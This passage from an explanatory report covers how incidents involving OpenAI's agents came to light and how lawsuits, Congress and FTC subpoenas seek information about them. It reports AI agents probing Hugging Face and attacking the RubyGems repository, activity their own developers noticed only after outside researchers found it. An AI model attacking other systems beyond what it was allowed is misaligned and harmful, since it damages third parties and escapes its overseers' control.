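Neither lawsuits nor insider reports would have helped with incidents that nobody inside OpenAI had noticed. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a software repository. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity.

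### Who brought the facts out

Most of what the public knows about these incidents came from the companies involved and outside researchers, not from lawsuits or whistleblowers. Hugging Face detected and announced the July attack. OpenAI and METR published the main reports, and the LASST complaint relies heavily on them. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found the probing from May. OpenAI says it had already disclosed the May event in its report, but researchers told Reuters that the activity went beyond what the report described. Both sides say they have found no evidence that the May activity was part of the July attack.

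Fear of legal trouble may have influenced what OpenAI published, but nobody outside the company can say how much. By 26 August it had received Alabama's subpoena and several states' requests to preserve documents. However, it had promised on 21 July to share its findings, and Hugging Face's announcement had already made it hard to stay silent.

Congress has had less success getting information from OpenAI. Turner, Scorah and Koch cite a complaint that the company refused to answer questions from members of Congress about other incidents. Individual members can't compel a company to answer, so getting answers would require a committee willing to issue a subpoena.

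The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can demand documents without waiting for Congress to act or an injured person to sue. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the FTC was investigating both companies by 30 September, amid scrutiny of incidents they hadn't previously disclosed. On 14 October, the FTC sent them civil subpoenas. According to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a person familiar with the investigation told Axios that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long, with questions about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to question senior executives and send demands to other AI organisations.

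The FTC's subpoenas could produce evidence that LASST's case may never reach, but mostly only the agency's staff would see it, because federal law generally keeps such documents confidential during an investigation. The agency's focus on consumers may also limit what it can do about a model that attacks another company during a test. Unlike in June, however, an employee who knows about an undisclosed incident could now report it to an agency that is already looking into the problem and can demand the documents to check her account.
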